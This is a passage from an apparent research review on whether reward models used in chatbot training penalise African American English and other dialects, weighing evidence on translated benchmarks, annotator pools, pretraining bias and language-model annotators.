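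The pretrained language model may also carry the bias before any annotator makes a choice. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, Llama-based models tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while Gemma-based models leaned towards words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

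The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In further runs, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed after that many. The study did not test dialect, but language models have rated AAE tweets as less intelligent than matched standard-English ones, so a reward model could plausibly inherit a bias against AAE as well.

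| Source of the bias | Expected pattern in the scores | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators dislike the dialect | Consistent penalty that matches their choices | Annotators with different preferences |
| Dialect is rare in the data | Less accurate predictions, and disagreement between training runs | More comparisons that include dialect |
| Pretrained model is already biased | Penalty that varies with the pretrained model and is visible before preference training | A different pretrained model, or enough preference data to override the bias |

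A consistent penalty could come from any of the three, so finding a penalty does not identify its cause. The most informative experiment would be to train several reward models on the same annotator choices, starting from different pretrained models, and compare their scores for parallel replies with those choices. If the annotators were evenly split, but every model built on Llama scored AAE replies lower and no model built on Gemma did, the annotators' preferences would not explain the penalty.

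The causes can also reinforce each other. If only a few hundred of 100,000 comparisons involve AAE, preference training does little to remove a bias against it that the reward model already had. Fair-minded annotators could not correct that bias, because they would rarely see the replies that reveal it.

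## Do reward models give dialect text lower scores?

Reward models give lower scores to replies that software has translated into African American English (AAE). Tests on AAE that people wrote have had mixed results, so it is unclear whether the models penalise the dialect itself or the odd text that the software produces.

### Translating a benchmark into AAE

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. It uses RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a good reply and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the good reply higher. The researchers removed items containing computer code, because translation could have broken the code, and translated the prompt and both replies of the remaining 1,843 items into AAE.

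They used two programs in sequence. The first changes grammar, using rules from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022). It drops "is" and "are", removes possessive endings and turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". The second, PhonATe, changes spelling to suggest AAE pronunciation, so "with" may become "wiff".

Mire and colleagues scored the items with 17 reward models. Twelve were ordinary reward models, and five were language models trained with DPO, which have no separate output for a score. For a DPO model, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of writing the reply after DPO to its probability before.

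All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, with a range from 1 to 7, and 12 of the falls were statistically significant.

### How one item went wrong

One RewardBench prompt is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The good reply is a polite refusal, and the bad one is just "1234". One of the DPO models scored the refusal higher. In the AAE version, the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the refusal explained that only "deh owner of deh device" should know the PIN, but the same model scored "1234" higher.

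Mire and colleagues describe this as a leak of private information, but the model may have understood the AAE prompt and marked the refusal down for its nonstandard English. The translation changed the refusal in seven places and left "1234" as it was. In four of the eight failures that the researchers print, the bad reply is a number or a single short sentence that the software left almost unchanged. The fall in accuracy therefore probably reflects both poorer judgement of AAE text and a penalty on whichever reply contains more of it.

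A four-point fall is also fairly small for this benchmark. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase RewardBench items in ordinary English. A standard reward model they had trained lost 5 points of accuracy on chat items, 7 on harder chat items and 12 on safety items. The comparison is rough because they used a different reward model and mix of items. Still, reward models make more mistakes after many kinds of rewording, so the AAE result alone does not point to a special problem with dialect.

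### Do replies in AAE score lower?

Accuracy measures how often a model ranks two replies correctly, but not whether it scores AAE lower overall. Mire and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores of the original texts with those of their AAE translations. All 17 models scored the AAE versions lower, with effect sizes (d) from 0.44 to 1.03.

This comparison probably changed the prompt as well as the reply. If it had kept the prompt in standard English, its effect sizes should match those from a separate test that did so, but they are mostly larger. Changing the prompt matters because reward-model training does not determine score differences between prompts, as the previous section explained.

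The fixed-prompt test avoids the problem. When the prompt was in AAE, every model scored the standard-English reply higher than the AAE reply, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 and an average of 0.57. If the differences between paired scores follow a bell curve and the effect size is measured in standard deviations of those differences, an average of 0.57 means the standard-English reply would score higher in about 72% of pairs.

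When the prompt was in standard English, the average effect was 0.62, so the dialect of the prompt made very little difference. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) found that the Black Americans surveyed tended to want standard English from chatbots in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. But a reward model that barely responds to the user's dialect would be poor at identifying the setting.

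### AAE that people wrote

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people wrote the AAE and other people translated it into standard English. Most were tweets. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) collected the other 346 from online writing and transcribed speech for *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*.

The models no longer consistently penalised AAE. Nine scored the AAE texts higher, six scored the standard versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Effect sizes ranged from 0.65 in favour of AAE to 0.34 in favour of standard English. The three models that favoured AAE most were DPO models, and the average effect among the 12 ordinary reward models was close to zero.

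This is weak evidence that reward models treat AAE fairly, because the texts were not replies to anything. The researchers had to leave the prompt blank. A reward model trained on chatbot conversations has probably seen few tweets paired with an empty prompt, so its scores for them may not mean much.

The two data sets were also translated in opposite directions, RewardBench from standard English into AAE and the tweets from AAE into standard English. If rewriting a text tends to make it slightly worse, it would lower the AAE scores on RewardBench and the standard English scores on the tweets.

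In a second analysis of the human-written texts, the researchers used a classifier to estimate how much each text resembled AAE. Nine of the 17 models tended to give lower scores to texts rated as more like AAE. But the texts in this analysis differ in content, so the lower scores could be due to what the tweets were about rather than their dialect.

### The same answer to two versions of a problem

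In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten newer reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems from ReDial, for which AAE speakers rewrote problems from standard benchmarks. Each reward model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the standard version of the problem and once after the AAE version.

Eight of the ten models showed a significant difference. Five scored the answer higher after the standard problem, and three scored it higher after the AAE problem. The direction of the difference also depended on the task. The table gives the average score after the standard problem minus the average score after the AAE problem, across all ten models.

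| Task | Standard minus AAE | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Yes |
| Maths | +0.04 | No |
| Logic | −0.08 | Yes |
| Planning | −0.14 | Yes |

Yang describes the effects as small, with none larger than 0.25 standard deviations. That limit is for the effect on each task when the models are pooled. The published test statistics imply larger effects for some individual models, up to about 0.42 for one made by Skywork.

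This test compares scores across prompts, but reward-model training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare, so even similar reward models may disagree. Ai2, an American research institute, built one reward model on the original version of Llama 3.1 and another on the version Meta further trained to follow instructions. The first scored answers 0.41 points higher when the problems were in standard English, and the second scored them 0.19 points higher when the problems were in AAE.

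Yang takes the reversal as a sign that reward models' dialect preferences are unstable. That may be true, but the reversal could also come from a part of the score that preference training doesn't determine. It would have helped to score both the right answer and a wrong one for each problem. If the right answer's lead were smaller when the problem was written in AAE, the reward model would be worse at judging answers for AAE speakers, regardless of how it scored the prompts themselves.

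The gaps could still matter when developers use reward models to filter training data, as the previous section described.

### Scores for single words

Yang also tested isolated tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Yang always used the same prompt as Christian and colleagues, which asked about the greatest thing ever. Each reply was a token that appeared only in the AAE texts, such as "wanna" or "lil", or only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" or "regardless".

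The AAE tokens scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher on average than the standard-only tokens. The scores are comparable because the prompt was fixed, and they count against the idea that reward models simply score AAE vocabulary lower. But the two sets of tokens differ in meaning. The standard-only tokens came from maths and programming problems, so many are probably words like "calculate", which is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model would score an AAE sentence against a standard sentence with the same meaning.

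### Before preference training

A bias against AAE could come from the pretrained language model, one of the three routes described in the previous section. Yang found that nine models with no preference training had an average prediction loss 0.56 higher per token on AAE problems than on standard English ones, so they typically gave each AAE token a little over half the probability they gave a standard English token.

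Yang also calculated how each text would change a model's parameters if the model trained on it. The directions of the changes from the standard English and AAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. This suggests that meaning was not the main influence on the direction of the change. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English problem had almost the same effect as putting it into AAE, with a similarity of 0.36.

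These results make an inherited bias plausible, but the scores for AAE tokens suggest that a model can assign a text low probability without giving it a low reward.

### Why the two studies disagree

The table shows how the tests differ. The fourth column matters most, since scores are only directly comparable when the prompt is the same.

| Test | Where the AAE was | Source of the AAE | Same prompt for both scores? | Result for AAE |
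|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, accuracy | Prompt and both replies | Software | Yes | 4 points less accurate |
| Mire and colleagues, overall scores | Probably prompt and reply | Software | Probably not | Lower, d from 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Mire and colleagues, replies to AAE prompts | Reply | Software | Yes | Lower, d from 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | Text with no prompt | People | Yes, but blank | Mixed |
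| Yang, reasoning problems | Prompt | People | No | Mixed |
| Yang, single tokens | Reply | People and software | Yes | Higher, d about 0.24 |

The low scores for AAE replies to AAE prompts are the best evidence of a penalty. They do not conflict with Yang's results for reasoning problems, because a reward model could give lower scores for AAE in a reply but not in a prompt. The fall in accuracy is also consistent with Yang's results, since the model ranks two replies to the same prompt each time. But both results come from text translated by software, and neither study tested full replies written by AAE speakers.

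Newer models might also be less biased. Mire and colleagues tested reward models built on language models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, while Yang's were built on later ones, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. No reward model appears in both studies, so it is unclear whether the difference in results comes from the age of the models or the design of the tests. An easy way to find out would be to run Yang's ten models on the translated replies with the prompt fixed.

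Both studies left out reward models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. These models may be more biased when they read two replies together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that language models tended to give AAE tweets lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones, even when they rated each tweet separately. The bias was worse when the models compared the two dialects directly.

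### Is the translated text really AAE?

Ziems and colleagues checked their grammar rules with AAE speakers from Atlanta. Three people judged each of 2,556 translated sentences. A majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, depending on the rule, but all three accepted only 58% to 85%. Agreement among the judges was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers later let speakers rewrite any translation that seemed unnatural, and the speakers rewrote about 30% of them.

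Small error rates add up in a long reply. If each change has a 95% chance of being acceptable, a reply with 20 changes has a 36% chance of all of them being acceptable. Ziems and colleagues also warn that their program uses every feature it can, so the text may seem exaggerated. Real speakers choose which features to use and when.

The spelling program is a bigger worry. AAE-speaking linguistics students gave its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. They were judging social media posts, where people do play with spelling, but few people would spell that way in a formal refusal.

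The examples Mire and colleagues print include some serious errors. "Manage" became "manned", and "each other" became "eat otha". A chatbot's "I cannot fulfill that request" became "I cannot fulfill no request", which in AAE would mean it can't fulfill any request. In a division problem, "45 divided by 9 is 5" became "45 divided ba 9 5", which runs the answer into the question. An AAE speaker could reasonably prefer the original replies.

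The dialect classifier also found little resemblance to AAE in the translated replies. It estimated the resemblance at 0.06 for the original good replies and 0.10 for the translated ones, compared with 0.19 for the standard versions of the human-written pairs and 0.39 for the AAE versions. The classifier was trained on tweets, which may explain why even standard tweets scored higher than translated chatbot replies. But the translation software raised the estimate by only 0.04, a fifth of the difference between the two human-written versions.

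Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond bad translation. Ziems and colleagues trained a language model on standard English film reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones. Its accuracy was 94.6% on standard text, 92.4% on translated text and 92.0% on text that AAE speakers had approved or rewritten. If translation errors had caused most of the drop, accuracy should have recovered on the third set. Yang found that language models lost about 3 points of accuracy on the AAE reasoning problems, but no more than 1.2 points when the standard problems contained random character errors or had been translated into another language. So AAE causes difficulties that ordinary noise does not. Neither result shows that a reward model would give a well-written AAE reply a lower score.

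The reward-model research lacks a comparison with other errors, like the one in Johnson and VanBrackle's essay experiment. Researchers could give standard replies as many random misspellings as the AAE replies have changed words, and see which replies' scores fell more. They could also apply the grammar rules without the spelling program. If most of the penalty disappeared, the strange spellings would be the main cause.

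The distinction also matters for training, because a reward model can only discourage text that the language model actually writes. A chatbot is very unlikely to write "deh owner of deh device" unprompted, so penalizing only such text would have almost no effect on the finished chatbot. A penalty on natural AAE, however, could remove it from the chatbot's replies.

### Other varieties of English

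The only direct evidence from reward models on regional English seems to be Yang's test of single tokens. Tokens found only in Chicano or Singaporean English scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than standard ones. The advantage was 0.13 for Appalachian English and close to zero for Indian English. These tokens have the same weakness as the AAE ones, and all of them came from rule-based translations. *Multi-VALUE* (2022), which supplied the rules, reports that speakers of the dialects judged each rule at least 81% accurate. But it lists 29 annotators for Chicano English, 11 for Indian English, four for Appalachian English, only one for urban African American English and none for Singaporean English.

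British English has had more attention, though not in tests of reward models. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched public preference, reward and safety data for words that differ between American and British English, such as "color" and "colour". Of 4.7 million matches, 81% were American. This does not mean that reward models penalise British forms. A reward model would learn to prefer American forms from annotators' choices only if those forms were more common in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones, and the 81% figure doesn't separate the two.

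*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested how well language models could work out what speakers were talking about in a conversation game, before and after the models were trained into chatbots. Turning the language model Mistral into the chatbot OpenChat raised accuracy by 36% for American English, 28% for Nigerian English and 20% for Indian English, and the gap between American speakers and the others grew. The study does not isolate any effect of a reward model.

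No published study appears to have tested reward models on second-language English, although second-language writers are central to the research on essay scoring. The closest is *Style over Substance?* (2026), which used language models as peer reviewers for 126 scientific papers, each in versions with native and non-native wording. With the default instructions, the models favoured the native version of 17% of the papers, the non-native version of 21%, and neither version of the rest. Three other sets of instructions gave similar results. This is mildly reassuring, but only about 48 papers produced a preference under the default instructions, too few for even a 60–40 split in favour of native wording to be statistically significant.

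## Is the make-up of the annotator pool what causes the bias?

The make-up of the annotator pool could be one cause, but no experiment has shown this for dialect. People from different backgrounds prefer different replies, and a language model trained on one group's ratings can behave slightly differently from one trained on another's. But in the largest experiment on the question, AAE speakers preferred an assistant that used standard English, so adding them to the pool might not remove a penalty on AAE replies. A bias could also come from the pretrained language model, or from the language models that developers now use in place of human annotators.

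### Who the annotators are

Some of the most detailed published data on annotators comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare the model's replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes the results of a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Of the respondents, 53% identified as Southeast Asian, 32% as white and 11% as Black. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Since 11% of 19 is two people, at most two respondents were Black Americans. OpenAI did not ask which variety of English they spoke.

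Other early pools were more American. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, 45% of the annotators who answered a survey were American and 30% were Filipino. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic sent its high-priority work to about 30 regular workers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as entirely US-based and 68% white.

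Headcounts like these can mislead because a reward model learns from annotators' choices, and some annotators make many more choices than others. About half of Anthropic's regular workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but that half usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. If a few very active annotators disliked AAE, they could affect the reward model more than the racial mix of everyone else.

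Hiring tests may also matter. OpenAI said it could not legally choose contractors by demographic group. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which reply was better, with a cutoff of roughly 75%. Meta tested the grammar and writing style of people it hired to produce training data for Llama 2, although Chalkidis notes that the people who compared replies may not have taken the same tests. A grammar and style test would favour people who are comfortable with standard English, whatever their race.

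Much less is public about recent models. Chalkidis examined documents that developers released between March 2022 and August 2025 for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found annotator demographics only in the early documents. Google said it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these included preference data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists who produces the data as an open question. Most annotators behind today's reward models probably favour standard English in formal writing, but outsiders cannot check this.

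### Do different groups prefer different replies?

The idea that annotators' backgrounds bias a model predates chatbots. Toxic-language classifiers disproportionately flag AAE (Törnberg, 2026, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*), and researchers suspected that the people who labelled the training data were the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes*, on how annotators' beliefs and identities bias the detection of toxic language. In other work summarised by Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) in *Whose Preferences?*, annotators from minority groups were more likely to flag comments as harassment. These studies make it plausible that an annotator's attitude to a dialect could affect a reward model, but labelling a tweet as toxic is a different task from choosing the more useful of two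 replies.

The best-known data on preferences come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered many conversations towards values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

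The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. One Llama model fell seven places when they counted only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa. Some of this movement is noise, because random samples of 100 people also gave unstable rankings. But people who had typed the same question, such as "Does God exist?", still disagreed about the answers, so differences in topic don't explain all of the movement.

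Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They drew 100 Americans at random, found the model that this group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. When all 100 were white, non-white Americans tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group would have picked. For the population as a whole, the all-white group's choice did slightly better, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the minority's loss.

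This is direct evidence that a pool's make-up can matter, but not that it matters for dialect. The researchers recorded ethnicity and English proficiency but not dialect. The models presumably answered almost entirely in standard English, so participants had few chances, if any, to choose between an AAE reply and a standard one.

Annotator pools also differ in more than demographics. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often give an answer without having a real opinion. Across two preference data sets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on a reply's harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Questions about dialect might be especially prone to this problem, because an annotator who has never thought about whether a chatbot should use AAE may pick the reply that looks more familiar.

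### Training on one group's ratings

To test whether the pool causes the bias, researchers would need to train the same model on judgements from pools that differ only in who the annotators are. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They split the ratings into equal-sized sets from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, and fine-tuned seven language models separately on each set. They used DPO, so they did not train a separate reward model.

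The groups' ratings did lead to different behaviour, but the differences were small:

| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White participants, compared with Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

The method for handling disagreement had a larger effect than the annotators' gender. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 relative to the original models, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between using women's and men's ratings.

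The result for race is hard to interpret because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged how emotionally aware the fine-tuned models were. Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than white participants had, so the two groups may have understood the term differently. A model that had learned the Black participants' standard perfectly could still score lower if GPT-4o-mini applied a different one. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether it agreed equally well with Black and white participants.

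The white and Black training sets probably also differed in more than the raters' backgrounds. Each participant rated only five replies, and each reply had about three raters, so the two sets must often have contained different replies. People in the same group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was 0.35 among white participants and 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who knows someone's race can therefore predict little about how that person will rate a particular reply.

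An earlier experiment found that training a model on the judgements of one group of annotators doesn't necessarily help it predict that group's judgements. Lerner and colleagues studied pairs of often toxic comments that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as a religion. Annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on labels from different groups of annotators. In this table, guessing would score 50%.

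| Labels used for training | Accuracy on white annotators' labels | Accuracy on non-white annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| White annotators | 66.5% | 58.4% |
| Non-white annotators | 58.1% | 55.6% |

The classifier trained on white annotators' labels was better at predicting both groups' labels. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the level of disagreement within each group may have contributed. Annotators were also predicting what the average American would say instead of giving their own opinion, which could have hidden real differences between groups. Still, the result suggests that adding a small number of AAE speakers to the annotator pool may not fix a dialect bias, because a few hundred inconsistent judgements might not be enough for a model to learn what those annotators have in common.

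### Whose opinions do reward models match?

If the annotator pool shaped a reward model's views, the model should agree most with people like its annotators. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely seven public reward models matched 60 American social groups. The questions came from opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. For each question, Elle scored every possible answer with the reward model and converted the scores into percentages that added up to 100. She then compared those percentages with the share of each group that had chosen each answer:

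alignment = average over all questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers. The distance measures how far responses would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of percentages into the other, so an alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

The reward models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. The simplest version of the annotator theory predicts otherwise, because early annotators were highly educated, and 89% of those in the InstructGPT survey had a degree. The comparison is loose, though, because Elle's reward models were trained on other data.

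The method itself may also favour some groups. Suppose a question has three answers and a reward model scores them equally, at 33% each. Its alignment would be 0.95 with a group that split 40/30/30, but only 0.63 with a group that split 80/15/5. A reward model that scores every answer equally would therefore appear closest to whichever group was most evenly divided. The ranking of education groups also varied more between reward models than most other rankings did, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.91 for income groups.

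A reward model's agreement with a group on political and social questions is weak evidence of how it treats that group's dialect. It could match the opinions of Black Southerners and still give a low score to a sentence in AAE.

### What AAE speakers want from a chatbot

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) found that AAE speakers favoured an assistant's suggestions in standard English over those in AAE. They had expected the opposite, and the annotator theory usually makes a similar assumption, that AAE speakers would choose AAE replies if asked. The researchers recruited 498 Black Americans who used AAE and understood it well. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of someone's watch. An assistant suggested an answer to each question, in AAE for one video and standard English for the other,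 and the participant could accept the suggestion or answer alone.

Participants accepted more suggestions from the standard-English assistant. They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and tended to prefer it when asked to choose. The researchers ran the same experiment with 487 speakers of queer slang, who also relied more on the standard-English assistant but had no clear preference between the two.

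The finding may depend on the setting. A factual quiz rewards accuracy, and people may associate standard English with reliable information. In the survey described in the previous section, Black Americans were more open to AAE from chatbots in informal conversation. Even participants who value AAE highly may have objected to a company's software imitating their dialect, which Basoah and colleagues compare to cultural appropriation.

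A reward model can't learn that distinction from the choices alone. If an AAE speaker rejects an AAE reply because it feels like mimicry, the data look the same as if a prejudiced annotator had rejected it. If a pool made up entirely of AAE speakers chose the standard reply 60% of the time, their choices would still train the reward model to score that reply about 0.4 higher, by the arithmetic in the earlier section on annotators.

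Research on other varieties of English suggests the same thing. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) studied nine national varieties, including Indian, Irish, Nigerian and Scottish English, but not AAE. They asked native speakers, mostly linguists, how common each grammatical feature of their variety was and whether a chatbot should use it. Depending on the variety, these annotators said chatbots should avoid up to 90% of the features listed in a standard linguistic database.

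Many of those features probably belong to speech rather than writing. Every annotator said that "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", was common in their variety but that a chatbot should not write it. Speakers of standard American English also use "like" this way, so rejecting it in a chatbot's reply isn't a sign of prejudice against a dialect. Oh and colleagues kept local vocabulary and spelling in the replies, such as "car park" for "parking lot" and "colour" for "color". A chatbot could therefore suit its users' variety of English without copying all of their grammar.

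The study used one expert or about three annotators for each variety, so the 90% figure is approximate. We also can't assume it applies to AAE, which has a different history and relationship to the standard. But it suggests that developers should ask dialect speakers what they want from a chatbot before treating every low score for a dialect reply as an error.

AAE speakers could still improve an annotator pool in other ways. They would be more likely to notice replies based on a misreading of an AAE prompt, such as taking "she be working" to mean "she is working now". They could also tell natural AAE from the garbled kind that translation software produces. Both would make the annotations more accurate, even if AAE speakers didn't prefer replies in AAE.

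### How much comes from pretraining

The clearest evidence that annotators aren't the only source of a reward model's preferences comes from Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama-based and Gemma-based models, described earlier. They first tested ten leading public reward models on 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. The two families differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in how they ranked words about achievement and words about relationships. Among their ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had an average of five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

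Those public models had different developers and training data. In each of the researchers' own pairs of reward models, described earlier, both models learned from the same set of choices. These sets ranged from about 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. Both models in a pair therefore had the same annotator pool, so its make-up could not have caused the remaining differences.

Even far more data may not close the gap. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because the team used a training method that preserves more of the original language model.

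The experiment covered values, not dialect, and it could reveal only differences between pretrained models. A bias that Llama and Gemma shared would not have shown up. Pretrained models may well share a preference for standard English, because they learn from much of the same internet text. If reward models built on several language models all penalised AAE, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the annotators were responsible. To rule out a shared bias, the researcher would have to compare the reward models' scores with the annotators' choices about AAE replies.

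### When the annotator is a language model

Developers increasingly replace human annotators with language models, which can compare thousands of replies quickly and cheaply. According to Chalkidis, Meta said that most of Llama 3's training data was "model-generated". For a reward model trained on a language model's choices, the race and dialect of human annotators may matter much less than which replies the language model tends to choose.

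Törnberg tested 19 language models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in two versions with the same content, one in standard English and one in AAE. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about the texts and their writers. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for the AAE version minus the share for the standard version, averaged over the models.

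| Judgement | AAE minus standard | Models that leaned this way |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated writer | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Would hire the writer | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent writer | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

These are very large differences. If a model called 90% of the standard texts professional, the average gap means it would call only about 13% of the AAE texts professional. However, the gap for professional tone varied widely between models, from −0.145 to −0.988.

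Part of the gap for professional tone may reflect how formal the texts were. The AAE versions included spellings such as "gon'" and word endings such as "-in'", which would also look informal in standard English. Törnberg did not include casual standard English as a comparison, so the experiment can't separate a reaction to AAE from a reaction to informality. Informality is a weaker explanation for the gaps in education and intelligence, since educated people often write informally. The study used only 35 pairs of texts, so the exact figures could also change with different texts.

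In a second experiment in the same study, Törnberg changed only the person's name in a short biography. All 19 models were slightly more willing to hire people with names associated with Black Americans than people with names associated with white Americans, by an average of 0.031, while AAE reduced willingness to hire by 0.305. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained the models to avoid discrimination by name, which is easy to test, but not by dialect. A developer who checked a model annotator for racial bias using names alone could therefore miss a bias against AAE.

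These results don't prove that the same models would reject AAE replies when annotating preferences, since a model might rate a reply as unprofessional and still choose it as the more helpful one. Still, a developer worried about the views of human annotators can recruit people who disagree with each other, but combining several language models would help much less if all of them lean against AAE, as these 19 did on professionalism and education.

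### What would settle the question

Majority annotation remains unproved as the cause of dialect bias in reward models. No experiment that trains the same reward model on pools of AAE speakers and other annotators has come to light. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run:

1. Write pairs of replies that have the same meaning, one in natural AAE and one in standard English, and mix them with ordinary pairs.
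2. Ask equal numbers of AAE speakers and other people to judge every pair.
3. Train one reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same pretrained model.
4. Repeat the training with annotators assigned to two groups at random, to see how much the scores differ by chance.
5. Compare the reward models' scores on new pairs of AAE and standard replies.

If the model trained on AAE speakers' choices penalised AAE much less than the other model, the make-up of the pool would be an important cause. If both models penalised AAE by the same amount and both groups of annotators had preferred the standard replies, the reward models would be reflecting a preference the groups share. If both models penalised AAE even though the AAE speakers had not, the penalty would most likely come from the pretrained model.

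## Where does the comparison between essay raters and preference annotators break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly because writing tests often require raters to reward standard English, while preference annotators have little reason to, and because annotators seldom see replies in AAE. Other differences strengthen the inference from raters to annotators. Annotators usually have to pick one of two replies, so a slight dislike of a dialect can decide the outcome, and there is no expert mark to check their choice against.

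As an argument by analogy, the inference has six premises:

1. Raters give an essay with AAE features a lower mark than an equally good essay without them.
2. Annotators work under similar instructions, so they react to the same features.
3. Standard English matters as much to the quality of a reply as to the quality of an essay.
4. Choosing between two replies brings out the reaction at least as strongly as giving a mark.
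5. Annotators see enough dialect in replies for a reward model to learn from their reactions.
6. Nobody corrects the choices against an independent standard before training.

If all six premises hold, a reward model fitted to the choices will score AAE replies lower. The Georgia experiment, in which AAE features multiplied an essay's odds of failing, supports the premise about raters, but the size of the penalty is uncertain. The other five premises depend on how similar essay rating and preference annotation are.

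### Training and instructions

Testing companies put a lot of work into making raters consistent. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Experts agree on marks for a set of sample essays.
2. New raters study the rubric and the samples, and take training on their own biases.
3. They take a qualifying test by marking essays that the experts have already marked.
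4. While they work, supervisors slip more pre-marked essays into the queue or re-mark some of the raters' essays.
5. Raters who fall short may have to retrain or stop marking.

For its TOEIC tests of English, ETS requires raters to pass a certification test before they start and a calibration test before every session.

Preference annotators may also have to qualify, but their instructions are different. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full guidelines for more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia commissioned from over 6,400 annotators. For each comparison, annotators rated both replies for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then chose the better reply, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The choice depended first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, then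 on clarity.

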